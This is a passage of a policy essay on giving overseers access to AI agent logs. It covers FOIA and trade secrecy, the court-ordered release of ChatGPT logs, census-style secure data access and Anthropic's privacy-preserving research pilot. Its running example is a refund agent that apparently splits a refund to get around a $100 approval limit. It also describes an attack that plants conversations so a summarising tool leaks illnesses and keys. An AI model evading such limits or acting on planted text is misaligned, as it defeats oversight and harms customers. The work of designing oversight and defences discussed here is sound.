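Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would expand access to logs the most, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies.

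### Once a federal agency holds the log

Anyone, including a competitor, may ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone else. For decades, many courts applied the exemption to information that companies had to submit only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information.

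The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required. A developer should therefore mark its traces as confidential and get the agency's assurance in writing before handing them over.

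Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The act does not cover an ordinary private auditor, who is bound mainly by contract. Neither the act nor Exemption 4 is meant to protect Dana, whose privacy comes under a separate exemption for personal information.

The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold records from Congress. An agency can also release commercial information if another law authorises it to, but it must usually warn the company first, and the company can then challenge the release in court. The Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. If an official reads traces on the company's own computers and takes no copy, there may be little for anyone to request apart from the official's notes.

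### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case in New York shows how courts weigh users' privacy against an outsider's need for logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and other publishers followed. The publishers asked for ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations and told the court it would have to decompress those in long-term storage before it could search their text. The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

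The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024. It included only consumer accounts, not business, education or API customers, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). OpenAI used software to remove names, passwords and other private details, a process one of its engineers had expected to take three to four weeks. The data was under a protective order, which limits what the parties to a lawsuit may do with evidence. OpenAI said the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants would have access. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reported that they could search all the conversations but could copy or print only what was directly relevant.

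In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about what "sample" meant. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI offered to search them and hand over those that involved the publishers' work. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement, but OpenAI denied that there had ever been an agreement on this point.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the publishers in November. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) used the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. It argued that the rest were private exchanges about matters such as money and immigration, by people with no part in the lawsuit. It cited a case against the weight-loss company Noom in which a judge had ordered a keyword search of users' chats instead of full disclosure. It also argued that de-identification could not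 guarantee anonymity, noting that the Times's own reporters had identified a user from AOL searches.

In a letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs (2025), a group of publishers, called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence and said that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) gives a better reason to refuse the search. When one side controls the search tool and decides what counts as a match, the other side cannot check that the results are complete or try a different theory. The same applies to a regulator who receives only the traces that a developer's search picked out.

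Judge Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but found that three safeguards were together sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. She also held that conversations without any of the publishers' text could be relevant, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of "fair use", which permits some copying without a licence. OpenAI (2025) complained in an updated objection that she had acknowledged the privacy concerns and then minimised them.

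District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. That standard is lenient, so the ruling does not mean every judge would have struck the same balance. OpenAI had relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court refused to let a regulator have thousands of wiretapped calls before the relevant ones had been separated out. Judge Stein distinguished those secret and possibly illegal recordings from conversations that users had chosen to have with ChatGPT. He also found no rule requiring courts to order the least intrusive form of disclosure.

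His point about choice would be weaker for agent traces, which also cover people like Tom. A court following the same reasoning might have to treat Tom and Dana differently, even though their details are in the same trace.

### What OpenAI handed over

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang counted 15.4 million logs, so each had an average of over 1,200 redactions. She called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI said it had used an AI redaction tool with additions of its own. It delivered a new version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

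The News Plaintiffs (2026) give the most detailed account of the sample's problems in their motion for sanctions. They say that even the second version hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. They also say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations they had chosen, because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their view, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched live web pages, the kind most likely to contain their recent work.

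In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that these were "recently discovered" and already anonymous, but that the parties still had to discuss privacy safeguards. The conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say OpenAI had de-identified 78 million of them by June 2023, long before it told the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million.

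In July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs contained substantial copying. Their lawyer accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026), and it described its own conduct as routine in a heavily contested lawsuit (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copyright claims needed a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

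Whoever is right about OpenAI's motives, the two sides argued for months about whether to share the logs, then found that the shared version was unusable. They could have discovered this much earlier by agreeing on a small test batch and checking whether the publishers could find their own articles in it.

A protective order also doesn't keep logs secret once they become part of the court's file. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the unsealing of ChatGPT conversations by the teenager who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that the judge rejected OpenAI's argument under the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what communications services may disclose about their users' messages. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as of instructions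 for making weapons.

### Does trade secrecy let developers avoid scrutiny?

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argues that trade secret protection can keep important safety information from the public. Almost any information qualifies as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. That includes system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Hattingh examined four state bills, among them early versions of the California and New York laws, that required developers to publish their safety plans but let them remove trade secrets. A new way of testing for dangerous abilities could be both a genuine trade secret and something the public needs to know about. Companies could also claim that merely embarrassing material was a trade secret, because the bills had no procedure for challenging a redaction.

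The final version of SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they can without revealing the redacted information, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could check a redaction later, but the act does not require anyone to do so.

Hattingh also fears that generous exemptions will be hard to withdraw. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and trade secrets count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency would be taking Monsanto's property if it disclosed pesticide data the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy. Data submitted after that promise ended did not have this protection. If states now let AI developers withhold anything they call a trade secret, developers may later be able to claim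 a reasonable expectation that it would stay secret. Hattingh proposes that the public interest in understanding catastrophic risks should override trade secrecy, and that state attorneys general should be able to contest redactions.

Developers can reply, with good reason, that a disclosed secret can't be made private again. Two intellectual-property specialists from the law firm Venable make this point in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026). They cite Waymo's lawsuit against Uber over self-driving car designs, in which the court treated the spread of secrets into a rival's engineering work as irreparable harm. Agent logs make the problem worse because publishing them would also disclose secrets that belong to the developer's customers.

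This is a good argument against publication but a much weaker one against confidential access. Trade-secret law requires the owner to take reasonable measures to protect the information, and an owner can do that while disclosing it to an auditor under a proper confidentiality agreement. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Trade Secrets Act were all written on the assumption that officials will sometimes see companies' secrets. Hattingh's worry applies most strongly to logs in the United States, because no federal agency there has a general power to demand agent traces. A developer can often decline to share them without proving that they contain secrets.

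A privacy objection can serve the same purpose as a trade-secret claim. In the ChatGPT case, the argument over the 20 million conversations was mostly about privacy. OpenAI's concerns were reasonable, since people confide in chatbots, but they were also an argument for letting OpenAI run the search itself. An overseer should ask for evidence behind a privacy objection, as it would for a trade-secret claim, and ask what alternative the company offers.

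### Promises to customers, and logs that do not exist

A developer may have promised not to share a trace. Business customers often negotiate contracts that restrict who can see their data, and Venable advises companies to make sure these contracts cover agents' logs and memory as well as training data. A regulator's legal demand will usually override such a promise, depending on the law behind it. For a voluntary audit, the developer still needs the customer's consent or a clause that already allows the audit.

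A company's privacy promises to its users matter too. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy. They allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The claim is unproven, but a company that plans to let auditors read traces should first say so in its privacy notice.

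Sometimes there is no trace to share. Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not store prompts or answers after the model responds. The deployer may still have a log on its own systems, so an investigator should ask both companies. Routine deletion can also destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. If the lamp shop deletes its agent's logs after 30 days and Tom complains after 40, nobody can establish what the agent read.

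### Checklist before sharing

1. Identify the law, court order or contract behind the request, or record that the disclosure is voluntary.
2. Stop automatic deletion of the relevant traces, and ask whether the developer, the deployer or both hold them.
3. Write down the overseer's question and which parts of the trace it requires.
4. List whose personal data is in those parts, including people who never used the agent, and the legal ground for sharing it.
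5. Check customers' contracts and the privacy notice, and get any consent that is missing.
6. Mark the trade secrets, give reasons, and agree who will decide if the overseer disagrees.
7. Get the recipient's duties of confidentiality, security and deletion in writing.
8. Find out whether a records request, a lawsuit or a legislature could obtain the export from the recipient.
9. Send a small test batch and ask the overseer to confirm that it can answer the question.

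## Choosing a level of access, with census research data centres as a model

Statistical agencies hold tax records, health surveys and census forms that researchers want to study but the law forbids the agencies to publish, so they offer the same information at several levels of detail. Anyone can download the published tables, but only approved people may use the most detailed records, which stay on the agency's own computers. A company can offer similar levels of access to its agent logs, although the census rules suit some overseers much better than others.

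The strictest form of access in the United States is through the network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. The US Census Bureau manages these centers, which are about 30 secure rooms, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve Banks.

### One researcher's route to the records

Nora Beck, a fictional economist, needs the Census Bureau's records on individual businesses to find out whether shops that start selling online employ fewer people.

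She first drafts a proposal with the help of the centre's administrator. Under the proposal rules from FSRDC (2026), her research must have a statistical purpose, which means describing groups, and cannot serve legal, regulatory or commercial ends. She has to show that public data can't answer her question. Her work must also benefit the Bureau's own programmes, for instance by finding errors in survey questions that few people have studied. Business records usually contain tax information, so she has to offer two such benefits, and the tax authority also reviews the proposal. Reviewers check the results she plans to publish for "thin cells", figures that rest on too few people or businesses.

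Once the Bureau approves the project, Nora gives her fingerprints, goes through a background check and attends an interview. She must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. She then takes a lifelong oath of confidentiality, which gives her "Special Sworn Status" and exposes her to the same penalties as the Bureau's employees. According to FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), these are a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

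In the secure room, the researcher works at a terminal with no hard drive, connected to the Bureau's servers elsewhere. She has no internet access. She can't bring in a laptop or memory stick, take her handwritten notes home, or let in a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Until the Bureau has cleared a result, she can't even tell people outside whether the effect was positive or negative.

The Bureau also keeps the public version of a dataset out of any workspace that holds the restricted version for the same year, because comparing the two could reveal how the Bureau disguised the public version. A company should likewise assume that anyone who sees both an export and the raw trace behind it can work out how the company disguised the export.

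Some researchers can later connect from home or the office, though never from abroad. Nora can't, because the Bureau doesn't allow remote work on projects with tax information.

Before any result leaves the data centre, Bureau staff check that it doesn't expose a person or business. They do an additional review if a project releases more than 5,000 estimates from one sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms. Enough figures about the same records can let someone reconstruct those records.

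### Waiting times, costs and unequal access

The U.S. Census Bureau takes up to 12 weeks to review a proposal, and in its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* it advises researchers to allow at least three to four months for the clearance and about six weeks for each output review. In the application system that the federal statistical agencies share, the average review in 2025 took 53 days for applications to a single agency and 129 days for those that involved several, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). At those speeds, Nora would wait roughly five to eight months to see her first record.

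The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly, but the host university may. Other agencies that use the centres set their own prices. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* lists a minimum of $3,000 a project for the national health statistics agency, which may add $1,800 for the clearance. BEA, which calculates America's GDP, planned to charge $7,744 for the first year of a project approved in fiscal 2027. Linking outside data on individuals to Census Bureau records costs at least $25,000 per dataset. Some universities, such as Tulane, pay for their own researchers' access, but not for other agencies' project fees.

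Few people go through this process. The agencies received 317 applications in 2025, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Newly Available Information on FSRDC Projects Using Census Bureau Data* lists just over 600 current and finished projects. Most of the institutions involved are rich. *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* (Castro, 2024) reports that 78 of the 125 member organisations, or 62%, were universities in the top category for research activity. In preliminary survey results, academics rated the usefulness of online access at 4.9 out of 5 and of in-person access at 3.3. Only 37% said they could easily find information about the centres.

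Fewer non-profits and government bodies responded to that survey than its organisers expected. They didn't seem to think the centres had much to offer them, according to *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, from America's DataHub Consortium. Being left out puts people at a real disadvantage, since the centres help economists publish more policy-relevant articles in leading outlets, according to *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*.

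Access can also stop without warning. Four agencies paused applications or withdrew data in 2025, mostly for lack of staff or money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cancelled most of the projects already using the data it withdrew. In June 2026 the education statistics agency was still turning away new applicants, according to NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026).

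An incident investigator can't wait five months, because the company may have deleted the logs by then. The slow steps therefore have to happen before the incident. A regulator or an industry body could vet a pool of investigators in advance, much as a researcher with active sworn status can start a second project without a new clearance. Companies could also agree on a standard contract. In Times Higher Education's *Academics frustrated by delays in releasing research data* (2020), Stanford researchers complained of long waits for corporate and government data, much of it spent renegotiating fairly routine terms.

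### The Five Safes

Nora's restrictions fall under five headings, which statisticians call the Five Safes. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), the UK's Office for National Statistics used four of them to plan a research data centre in 2003 and had added the fifth, safe data, by 2008. The same headings apply to an investigator who wants to read the trace of Dana's refund.

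| Heading | Question | Nora's project | The refund investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | An approved proposal with a statistical purpose | A written question: did the agent evade the $100 limit, and why? |
| Safe people | How far can the data holder trust the users? | Background check, oath and training | A vetted investigator with a confidentiality agreement |
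| Safe settings | How well does the place protect the data? | A room with no internet | A supervised terminal that blocks copying |
| Safe data | Is the level of detail right? | Detailed records of each business | The whole trace, without the payment key |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose anyone? | Staff check every figure | Someone checks that the report doesn't identify Dana or Tom |

The name is a little misleading, because a system does not have to be strict under every heading. Each heading is a scale, and the combination has to be safe enough. When an agency puts a file on the internet, it cannot control who downloads it or why, so it can protect the data only by removing detail. In a secure room, the agency controls the people, the setting and the outputs, so it can leave nearly all the detail in. A file downloaded under licence falls in between, because researchers have made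 promises about how they will use it but may be careless, so the agency removes a good deal of detail first.

The same trade-off applies to the refund trace. If an auditor takes it home, the company can't tell who else reads it or whether someone matches the two $90 payments against other records. The company's only technical protection is whatever it removed from the trace beforehand. In a supervised room, a reader who suspects that the customer is Dana can't search the web to confirm it or leave with a copy, so the company can keep the order number and dates that the investigator needs.

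Ritchie, who helped to develop the framework, has suggested that the data holder should decide on the level of detail last, once it knows who needs the data, why, and where they will use it (cited in Green and Ritchie). This is good advice for agent logs, because data holders may be tempted to start with redaction. OpenAI, for example, redacted its ChatGPT sample too heavily because it took too little account of the court order that already restricted the sample's readers.

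Critics, including Culnane, who helped to identify patients in the Australian health data, find the framework too vague. Green and Ritchie reply that Culnane and co-authors treat "safe" as an absolute standard, which it was never meant to be. That is a fair reply, but nobody has worked out how much extra supervision makes up for a given amount of extra detail, so two careful people can apply the Five Safes to the same trace and reach different answers. Green and Ritchie accept that the framework doesn't state a solution and that organisations can turn it into a box-ticking exercise. They also limit their discussion to public-sector research. If a developer says that its log access is "Five Safes compliant", an overseer should ask what it does under each heading.

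### A ladder of access for agent logs

A company can share information from its agents' traces at five levels, from the least revealing to the most:

1. **Public summary.** The company describes its agents, their rules and any known incidents for anyone to read.
2. **Aggregate answers.** The overseer asks a question, and the company runs it over many traces and returns only counts or group descriptions.
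3. **Synthetic logs.** The company generates artificial traces that resemble the real ones.
4. **De-identified export.** The overseer receives edited versions of real traces.
5. **Raw logs in a protected environment.** The overseer reads the original traces on a controlled system and takes out only what passes a review.

For the lowest level of access, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the capabilities of the models they use internally, how staff use them, and the safety measures and governance that apply to them. They intend this list for both public documents and private reports to regulators.

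The right level of access depends on the question. The table below pairs each question about the lamp shop with the lowest level that could be enough to answer it.

| Overseer's question | Lowest rung | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the shop require a manager's approval for large refunds? | Public summary | The shop can confirm the rule without publishing the $100 figure |
| How many orders last quarter had several small refunds that together exceeded the limit? | Aggregate answers | The answer is a count |
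| Can the auditor's software detect split refunds? | Synthetic logs | The company can plant invented split refunds for the software to find |
| Did the agent break the approval rule on this order? | De-identified export | The auditor needs the details of the two payments, but not Dana's name |
| Did something in the emails lead the agent to split the refund? | Raw logs | Editing could remove the words that caused it |
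| Which of Tom's details did the agent read? | Raw logs | The export would leave his details out |

Overseers should usually start with a low level of access and agree beforehand on what would justify a higher one. If the shop expects no split refunds and the query counts 40, the auditor could ask for exports of those 40 runs, then read the raw trace of any that the exports don't explain. The auditor should also check a count of zero, because a badly worded query can miss relevant cases, as the keyword search for refusals did. To do this, the auditor could ask to see a random sample of the refunds that the query didn't flag.

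A higher level of access is sometimes safer than the lowest one that works. The company can't reliably recall exported data, and the risk that someone identifies Dana from it grows over time. If an investigator instead reads the raw trace in a supervised room, no copy leaves. For a question about a single run, this may protect Dana better, even though the investigator sees her name. For thousands of runs, an export could easily be safer, because the investigator in the room would see thousands of names.

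### How the ladder compares with evaluators' access levels

Existing proposals for outside access are mostly about testing models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for evaluators who check whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack.

At the first level, evaluators can question the model before release, read its chain of thought and see basic information such as the system prompt. At the second, they can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The third level adds access to the model's internal calculations and to the company's full reports and transcripts from its own tests. Evaluators have at least 20 business days at the first two levels, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose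 AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations. They have longer at the third.

None of these levels includes the traces of agents' work for customers, so a company could grant the highest level of access without letting anyone see the trace of Dana's refund. A serious investigation may well need both the model and the traces.

The proposal treats time as part of access, and a system of access levels for logs should do the same. Two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. An investigator who gets raw logs for two days may learn less than one who can study an export for a month.

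Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can't generally replace another. Some hidden flaws are very hard to find by questioning a model, however much documentation the evaluator has. Similarly, refund statistics can't explain why the agent split Dana's payment, however many there are. The Five Safes let a company exchange one protection for another, but that doesn't make different kinds of evidence interchangeable.

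Attestation is one weak form of access in their paper. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluator METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company could make similar statements about its logs at almost no risk to privacy, but an overseer would still have to take the company's word, so attestation belongs near the bottom of the range of access levels.

Charnock and colleagues believe that companies could offer the second level now, with safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Their view is plausible because it is based on practice in other industries, but they have not tested it on agent logs full of strangers' emails.

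### Where the census analogy fails

Census rules are written for people like Nora, who want averages. She may not use the records to make a decision about a particular person or business, and the Bureau never releases information about one. The refund investigator, however, wants to know what one agent did with one order, and the finding might lead to a penalty. The investigator's report would break census rules because it describes a single case and could be used for enforcement.

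Census law protects even the copies that people and businesses keep of their own census forms. Courts can't use those copies as evidence without the consent of the person or business concerned. Agent logs have no comparable protection, so if overseers collect them in one place, litigants will ask the overseers for them.

The census system has another route to access. The Bureau can give sworn status to someone whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau itself. According to the FSRDC proposal rules, people with legal oversight duties may need to see an individual's actual survey response. This route fits incident investigators better because they have more in common with these inspectors than with Nora.

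The Bureau also has little at stake in Nora's results, since nobody will fine it if she finds that online selling eliminates jobs. Even so, it has wide discretion over access. Nobody has a right to sworn status, every project must benefit the Bureau, and reviewers may turn down sensitive topics or consider the effect on public trust. An AI company with the same powers could reject an inquiry into its agents' dishonesty because it was sensitive, brought the company no benefit and might damage trust in its products. Companies should therefore copy the census system's security without adopting its grounds for refusal.

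The records also differ. The Bureau keeps names, addresses and social security numbers out of the research centres, and its own specialists link people's records before researchers see them. Nora's most detailed data on a person would therefore lack the obvious identifiers. A raw trace still contains all of them, so the highest level of access exposes more than a census research centre does. The company should at least block out passwords and keys.

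Finally, Nora could go to prison for a leak, while a private auditor who leaks a trace will usually face only a claim for breach of contract. The Five Safes framework implies that weaker control over people calls for tighter control elsewhere, which is a reason to have private auditors read sensitive traces in a supervised environment instead of downloading them.

### Who should control access

Companies have a good reason to keep their logs on their own systems, because every extra copy could be stolen or sought in a lawsuit. But a company can store the logs without also deciding who reads them, which traces they see and whether an objection is valid. A company that controls all of this can limit an audit without formally refusing anything, by picking a friendly auditor, allowing only a few days and narrowing the search.

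A regulator with legal authority is the obvious body to make those decisions. It can compel a reluctant company to cooperate, and its officials often face legal penalties for leaks. However, no American federal agency has such authority over agent traces in general, and copies in an agency's files attract freedom-of-information requests. The pauses in 2025 also showed that access can be interrupted when an agency runs short of staff.

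An independent custodian could do the job instead, as some already do for research data. CASD in France and the NORC Data Enclave in the United States give approved researchers secure access to data that other organisations collected. American statistical agencies are considering a shared secure computing environment as part of the planned National Secure Data Service. NCSES hopes the service could help with cross-agency data-linking projects that the present system can't support.

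Agent incidents pose the same linking problem. The developer may hold the refund agent's reasoning, the shop has the mailbox, and the payment service has its own record of the two refunds. A custodian could link all three for an investigator without showing any company the others' logs.

It would also concentrate many companies' secrets in one place, making it an attractive target for hackers. Staff who examine several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a risk that Charnock and colleagues raise about evaluators. A custodian that negotiates its fees with each company also has a reason to keep those companies happy. Funding it through a levy set by law would make it more independent.

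For now, the best arrangement is probably to split control between the company and an outside body. The company stores the logs and provides the secure environment. A regulator decides who may enter and which traces they may open. Where no regulator has authority, an independent custodian named in the audit contract makes those decisions. The company can object under a procedure like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, and the outside body rules on the objection. After a serious incident, the company should also give the outside body a sealed copy of the relevant traces, so that it doesn't control the only copy of the evidence about itself.

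A routine audit of the lamp shop needs far less. A sensible contract, a few counts and some exported traces are enough, provided the shop and its auditor have agreed who will settle any dispute.

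## Answering overseers' questions without handing over the logs

Aggregate answers, the second level of access, let an overseer learn how often agents split refunds without reading individual refund records. The overseer's question, called an aggregate query, runs on the traces on the company's servers, and the overseer receives only totals or group descriptions.

A keyword count can mislead, as the search for refusals did, but a language model can answer questions about meaning, such as whether an agent gave a misleading account of its work. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups ask questions of this kind about its users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic (2026) believes the resulting studies were the first public independent research on an AI company's own usage data.

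### Anthropic's pilot

The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly named Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, leaving out private details.
2. Software tallies the multiple-choice and numerical answers, and groups open-ended answers that have similar meanings.
3. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
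4. Claude writes a title and a short description of each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

The three groups each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample is the most relevant to agent logs because it came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

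| Group | Subject | Early finding | Descriptions altered or removed | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | How people divide work with AI | Over half of conversations involved handing over work that affects others or is hard to undo | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | People pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed | 3.33% | 3.85% |
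| METR | Time saved by coding agents | Newer models appear to save more time | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the procedure. The partnerships began in February. Each research team proposed its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the tool could run. The researchers then tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. They could revise the questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them and the company ran them on its users' data. Staff read every group description before passing it on. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and never saw the users' conversations.

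Anthropic could review the write-ups only for user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy and anything that might help people break its usage policies. It asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method, but the researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed it. It shared most of the groups that described misuse of Claude, but held back descriptions of how users got around its safeguards and told the researchers why.

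That rule made sense for results Anthropic was about to put online, but an auditor checking the safeguards would need the part it removed. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew, paid for the runs and had the final say on what to share. A regulator would need firmer rights than those partners had.

The pilot excluded customers on business plans and anyone using Claude through its API, so a shop that built its refund agent on the API would not have appeared in any of the studies. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

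### Answers that nobody can check

The researchers saw Claude's categories but not the conversations behind them, so they could not easily tell when a category was wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question about a conversation even when the conversation contains no relevant information. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting down. Similarly, if Claude is asked to identify a problem in every conversation, it will report problems even in conversations that have none.

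The descriptions also tend to exaggerate. Anthropic's instructions to Claude slightly favour groups that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Tamkin and colleagues found that the tool sorted 94% into the right broad category by topic, but they did not validate its answers to questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are closer to what an overseer would ask.

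Anthropic's staff fix bad questions by rewriting them over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. The WildChat rehearsal helped less than Anthropic had hoped, because people use WildChat more casually than Claude. Anthropic reports that some questions worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's data. One of Oxford's questions worked so badly that Anthropic removed all the answers to it, and the percentages in the table exclude it.

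An auditor can avoid much of this by using multiple-choice questions with a "not applicable" option, as Anthropic recommends for measuring how common something is. The auditor should also read a random sample of the traces behind each answer, under supervision. If 30 of 100 supposed split refunds turn out to be ordinary ones, the auditor can correct the total.

Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run. The legal reviews and the reading of every description probably cost far more than the computing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would cost about $122, or perhaps several times that with the pilot's longer lists of questions. Overseers who ask the same approved questions every quarter could avoid repeating some of the reviewing and reading.

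### Can anyone be identified from the descriptions?

Anthropic published a threat model for the released data, which sets out what an attacker might want and be able to do. It assumes an outsider who knows the method, can search public sources and has the most capable AI models. An attack succeeds if it does any of the following:

- links an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it;
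- reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person;
- reveals something about a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation;
- links an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product.

An attacker can do harm without narrowing the search to one person. Narrowing it to twenty may be an acceptable risk for a group about swimming, but not for one about ending a relationship.

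Anthropic gave the threat model and the descriptions to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London. The testers had two weeks to attack and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They identified no users and achieved none of the listed harms. They linked one group to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because descriptions can repeat wording specific to a tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since the project's users remained unknown, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. The appendix doesn't state the current minimum.

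The same weakness could matter more for agents at work. Every trace from the lamp shop contains the shop's instructions, so a description of those traces might repeat the refund limit. Requiring at least 1,000 customers in each group wouldn't prevent this if they all used the same shop. A company that answers questions about its business customers' agents should therefore also require several deployers in each group.

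The Imperial test is good evidence that outsiders can't easily identify people from this release, but it provides little evidence about attackers who plant conversations for the tool to read. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) disagree in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on WildChat data, added invented medical chats, and planted messages designed to make the tool reveal each patient's illness. The attacker already knew the patient's age, gender and five symptoms.

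When Claude models ran the tool, the attack revealed the illness in 26% of cases with 1,000 chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Every answer the attack produced was correct. Across four families of models, Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness. In a separate test on 100 invented coding chats, the attack recovered 56% of the secret keys, though the users in those chats had asked for the key to appear unchanged.

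Anthropic replies that an attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates or the researcher's question in advance, and would have to get enough planted conversations into a random sample of very heavy traffic. Annamalai and colleagues counter that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's design. (Kairouz works at Google and helped design a system that competes with Clio.) The attack probably would not have worked on the pilot, which was larger than any of their tests and had no precedent for an attacker to plan from. A regular audit with the same questions every quarter would be an easier target.

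### How exact totals give people away

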